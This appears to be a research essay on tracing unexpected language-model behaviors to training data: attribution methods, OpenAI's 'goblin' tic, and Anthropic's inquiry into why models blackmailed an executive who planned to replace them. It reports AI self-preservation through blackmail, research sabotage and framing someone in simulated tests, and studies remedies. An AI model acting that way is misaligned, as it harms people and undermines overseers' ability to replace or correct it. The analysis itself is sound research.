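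Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets that mixed normal examples with misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They filtered each dataset by the methods' scores and retrained the model. On all four, Concept Influence changed the model's behavior more predictably than ordinary influence functions did, with almost the same amount of computation. A model trained on all of the insecure-code data scored about 1 out of 100 for evil, and a model trained on a highly ranked subset scored roughly ten times as high.

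A faster version skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of 1,170. It worked well when the training data resembled the misbehavior, but sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes. It would probably also miss the number lists used in subliminal learning.

The version that needs less compute did best on a real collection of conversations. Training on the whole collection raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that this version rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. These methods require an investigator to decide in advance which concept matters, so they are less useful for a behavior that nobody can yet describe.

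### Telling a failed method from an unexpected cause

One can test whether surprising examples contributed to a behavior by retraining without them and comparing the result with retraining without a similar random group. If the results don't clearly differ, other examples may have compensated for the missing ones. Removing the surprising examples from a dataset that already lacks the expected ones can help rule this out, provided a model trained without the expected ones still shows some of the behavior.

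Dai and colleagues ran the main comparison for grammar, and the surprising sentences passed. Yu and colleagues' invented facts support the other explanation, because no unexpected document could have taught the model those facts. Both explanations are therefore correct in some cases. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the surprising sentences, so we don't know whether lines like "Buenos Aires, October 23." taught the model anything. Removing many such lines and retraining would show whether they did.

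Researchers can test an attribution method by repeating one training run with some data left out. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. Scores from a method that follows the training steps had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects of leaving out each passage, and MAGIC's scores had a correlation of 0.833. These correlations suggest that attribution can work well when it follows the training process closely, at least for a short run and single passages.

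Any such test needs controls like Nautiyal's ranking by gradient size. Researchers should also choose the attribution method before they see the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could otherwise pick whichever method supports their preferred claim.

The main obstacle is the amount of compute these tests need. Dai and colleagues trained 270 small models, which took about 5,700 processor-hours. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes a correction for random variation between runs that gives equally accurate linear datamodeling scores with two to five times fewer retrainings. This makes larger tests more practical, though they still need a lot of compute.

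The most informative next experiment would be to plant a behavior in the pretraining data of a much larger model, using many differently worded documents. Researchers would then retrain the model several times, removing either the planted documents, the method's other top-ranked documents, or a matched random group. If the method ranked the planted documents highly and correctly predicted the effect of removing the other top-ranked documents, its assumptions would be good enough for that kind of behavior. If it missed the planted documents and removing its top-ranked documents made no difference, its assumptions would have failed.

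## Does a successful fix show what caused a behavior?

Unlike researchers who plant a cause, developers who find an unexpected habit in their own model don't know in advance what caused it. They usually have to stop the habit whether or not they can explain it. A change to training can make the habit disappear without reversing its cause.

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an investigation of this kind. OpenAI found the cause of its model's behavior mainly by searching its training records, while Anthropic relied more on seeing which fixes worked.

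### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

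These counts showed that the habit was real, but not where it came from. Users might simply have started asking about different things.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere. OpenAI notes that a general trend in internet language would have spread more evenly. But the concentration in Nerdy could also come from the prompt itself, which may encourage such metaphors, or from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may like talking about fantasy games.

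The company then compared answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' interests can't explain this, because the task was the same. The prompt's wording alone can't explain it either, because training was encouraging the words. The reward may have favored something else that came with the words, such as playfulness, but training would have made the words more common either way.

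The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it did not directly explain the third of creature mentions that occurred without that prompt. OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. It concludes that the habit transferred from one to the other. The matching rises make two unrelated causes unlikely, but a single cause that acted in both settings, such as another reward, could also have produced them. Training again without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run.

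Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when this kind of transfer happens. They fine-tuned two small models to say "goblin" under each of 15 system prompts, then tested them under the other prompts. The habit spread widely when the models had learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly did not spread when they had learned it under some of the other prompts. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other behaviors. Habits tended to spread less when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models).

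With a playful prompt, goblin mentions were about 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others. Transfer is therefore possible but not automatic. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because two rates can grow by the same proportion and still be very different. If mentions rose from 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.05% of other answers, both would have grown fivefold. Zhao and colleagues also trained on written examples rather than with rewards, so we can't infer from their results how far the Nerdy habit should have spread.

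### What the later models added

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 dropped. This fix provides little evidence about training. Nerdy produced two thirds of the mentions, so switching its users to ordinary responses would have removed almost that share even if the model's weights had not changed.

GPT-5.5 gives better evidence. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the habit must have entered the model during training. OpenAI found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes a tic more common in the model's answers, the company trains on some of those answers, and the tic becomes more common still.

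OpenAI does not explain why the reward favored creature words, and says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. It also does not say how much of the spread came from direct transfer and how much from reused answers. Its fixes can't show this, because the company both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, either change could be responsible.

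The case that the Nerdy reward contributed is still strong, because it does not depend on those fixes. The investigators could directly examine what training encouraged, as Goodfire did when it studied Olmo 3's preference data.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also needed a quick remedy. It gave the model in Codex, its coding tool, an instruction never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant, which The Decoder quotes. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins. However well the instruction worked, its success would not show that the goblins came from its absence.

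### Three explanations for blackmail

Anthropic's inquiry began with a more serious behavior. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. Each model managed the company's email and was instructed to promote American interests. It read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario to close off other options, for example by implying that the chief executive was unreachable.

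Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1, 15% for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 4 Maverick.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's behavior:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
2. Other parts of training, such as those that teach skills, had generalized badly.
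3. Safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on expectations it had formed in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training Anthropic gave Claude 4 was ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the Claude character the model learned in safety training was holding the behavior back, but it doesn't show where the behavior came from.

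Kutasov and colleagues also changed the model's expectations without changing its later training. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, then on the usual chat examples. The stories were not about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them.

Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model. Versions that started out better aligned kept their lead, and even the baseline improved. The researchers treat both results as evidence against the first two explanations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, also reports a scaled-down version of post-training in which misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. If post-training had been rewarding blackmail, misbehavior should have risen.

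These runs are good evidence against the first explanation. They are weaker evidence against the second because it concerns the rest of training, while the runs used alignment data and environments that target harmlessness. A test of the second explanation would compare models trained with and without the suspected coding or agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues mention such comparisons as a way to test a suspected cause, but do not report one for blackmail.

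### Several remedies for one behavior

The researchers found several changes to training that worked. The first three rows of the table give average results for Claude Sonnet 4 across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The fourth row covers only blackmail.

| Change to training | Effect on misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | From 22% to 15% |
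| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | From 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data |
| Examples of thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | As good as the best result above, with 1/28 of the data |
| Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs | From 65% to 19% |
| Unused tools and more varied system prompts in reinforcement learning | A small but significant improvement |

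A successful remedy doesn't by itself show what caused a behavior. This table lists at least four additions to training that each changed the behavior: ethical reasoning, practice at giving advice, good stories and tools. In one sense, then, having too little of any of these was a counterfactual cause. The results support the claim that safety training had gaps, but they don't show what pushed the model toward blackmail.

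A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model's tendency to blackmail is

f + h + r − s,

where f is the push from fiction about evil AI, h the push from stories about human blackmailers, r the push from reinforcement learning and s the restraint from safety training. The model resorts to blackmail when the total is above zero. If the three pushes add up to 3 and s is 1, the total is 2. Raising s to 4 brings the total down to −1 and ends the blackmail, whichever push was responsible. Removing the fiction would give −1 if f was 3, but would leave the total at 2 if f was 0. To learn about f, one has to change f.

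A successful fix can still favor one cause over another, but only to the extent that the fix was more likely to work if that cause was the real one. Suppose good stories had a 90% chance of fixing the behavior if evil-AI fiction caused it and an 80% chance if something else did. Their success would then raise the probability that the fiction was the cause from 50% to only 53%.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes this objection to the blackmail inquiry. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. The paper offers two alternative explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have cast itself as a disgruntled employee, following the many stories in which one human blackmails another. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, which blackmail would serve. In both cases, many positive stories could have overwhelmed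 the original cause.

One commenter in the same discussion defends Anthropic by separating the cause of the behavior from its remedy. The commenter argues that expectations from pretraining clearly matter, because positive stories changed the model's behavior even after later training, and that fiction isn't ruled out as the cause just because other data worked better as a remedy. This seems right, but it supports only the broader claim that pretraining matters, not the narrower one that text about evil AI was responsible.

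The explanation based on human stories has some experimental support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. A model can therefore learn from human characters to turn harmful when provoked, although this experiment used fine-tuning and didn't involve blackmail.

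The 16 models, from different developers, were presumably trained on much of the same internet text, yet their blackmail rates ranged from zero to 96%. That text may have contributed to the blackmail, but it was not enough on its own to produce it.

### A fix that leaves the cause in place

An experiment with a planted cause shows how a remedy can work without reversing anything. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign ships to trade routes. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

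Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favored profit cut this figure to 13%. In conversation, both versions of the model knew the charter's rules and endorsed them at about the same rate.

If an investigator who didn't know about the documents had wanted to stop the model from following the charter, the 164 examples would have been a very successful fix. But the investigator would have learned nothing from them about the 190 million tokens that caused the behavior. The same could be true of the advice examples that stopped Claude's misbehavior.

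### Corpora that differ in how they portray AI

Testing whether text about evil AI causes misbehavior would mean training models from scratch on datasets that differ only in how they portray AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggested filtering out "AI doom" text, on the theory that a model could learn from it that powerful AIs tend to be misaligned and then behave that way.

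Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the closest experiment so far. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each:

- The first learned from ordinary web text.
- The second learned from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent beings.
- The third learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs choose a misaligned action.
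- The fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs choose an aligned action.

The researchers then gave the models scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written the synthetic documents to match one set of questions and held out a second set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

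| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because those models were trained on the same ordinary text and similar amounts of synthetic text about similar scenarios. The main difference is what the AIs in the synthetic documents did, and the models' results differ widely even on questions the documents didn't cover. This is direct evidence that the way pretraining text portrays AI can change a model's choices.

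The evidence that negative portrayals do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the share of misaligned answers only from 45% to 51% on one set of questions and not at all on the other. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned answer 50% of the time, so the increase could partly reflect less consistent answers. Filtering had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral and positive discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines.

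Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model that had read extra documents about aligned AIs chose it 9% of the time. The model that had read extra documents about misaligned AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, though it had done worse before post-training. Early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to correct. When the researchers added the documents about misaligned AIs only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

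Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models were also too small to act as agents, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than finding an affair in an inbox and deciding to use it. These results make Anthropic's explanation more plausible without showing that it is correct for Claude.

Even perfect filtering could be misleading if fiction about evil AI and stories about human blackmailers are each enough to produce the behavior, because removing one would leave the other. A better experiment would compare models trained on four collections: one complete, one without evil-AI fiction, one without stories about human blackmail, and one without either. If blackmail disappeared only with the fourth collection, either kind of text would be enough to produce it. Every model would need the same safety training and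 enough capability for the original test, and each collection would need training runs with several random seeds.

### How the conclusion became firmer

In their research post, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but none of their experiments removed science fiction from the pretraining data. Their main conclusion is about gaps in safety training.

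Anthropic went further in its announcement on X, saying it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). It added that post-training at the time had made the behavior neither worse nor better.

News reports mostly followed the announcement. Euronews (2026) wrote that Anthropic thought it had found the reason in fictional stories about AI. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) described the behavior as "primarily the result" of such text. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) made the strongest claim, that the company had traced the behavior to science fiction, but later calls the explanation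 plausible and says that whether it is complete "is harder to say".

The headlines reported a belief about the behavior's origin as if it were a finding, and left out the gaps in safety training, for which Anthropic had better evidence. A reader could easily have concluded that the company had removed the stories and the blackmail had then stopped.

### Which steps needed private records

Some steps in these inquiries were open to anyone who could send prompts, while others required records that only the developer had.

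| Step | What it required |
|---|---|
| Measuring blackmail rates, or changing the AI's name | Sampled answers |
| Finding that 2.5% of responses contained 66.7% of goblin mentions | Usage records |
| Comparing reward scores for answers to the same task | The reward and the answers written in training |
| Tracking creature words as training progressed | Checkpoints, or samples saved during training |
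| Finding creature words in the fine-tuning examples | The fine-tuning data |
| Noticing that safety training was almost all chat | A description of the training data |
| Testing new training examples on Claude | The weights, or permission to fine-tune |
| Testing whether gains lasted through reinforcement learning | The weights and the training environments |

An outsider who knew the Nerdy prompt could have compared answers with and without it, and might have found that goblins appeared more often with it. But without the reward scores, the outsider could not have told whether the prompt's wording or the training behind it was responsible. Anthropic was in this position with the other developers' models. It could measure how often they resorted to blackmail, but could not examine their training or retrain them to find out why.

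Tice and colleagues pretrained their own models, using about 20,000 processor-hours for each, so they didn't need private records. This approach can show how a kind of text can affect a model. To learn how it affected Claude Opus 4, someone would need Anthropic's pretraining data and enough computing power to train a comparable model without the suspected stories.
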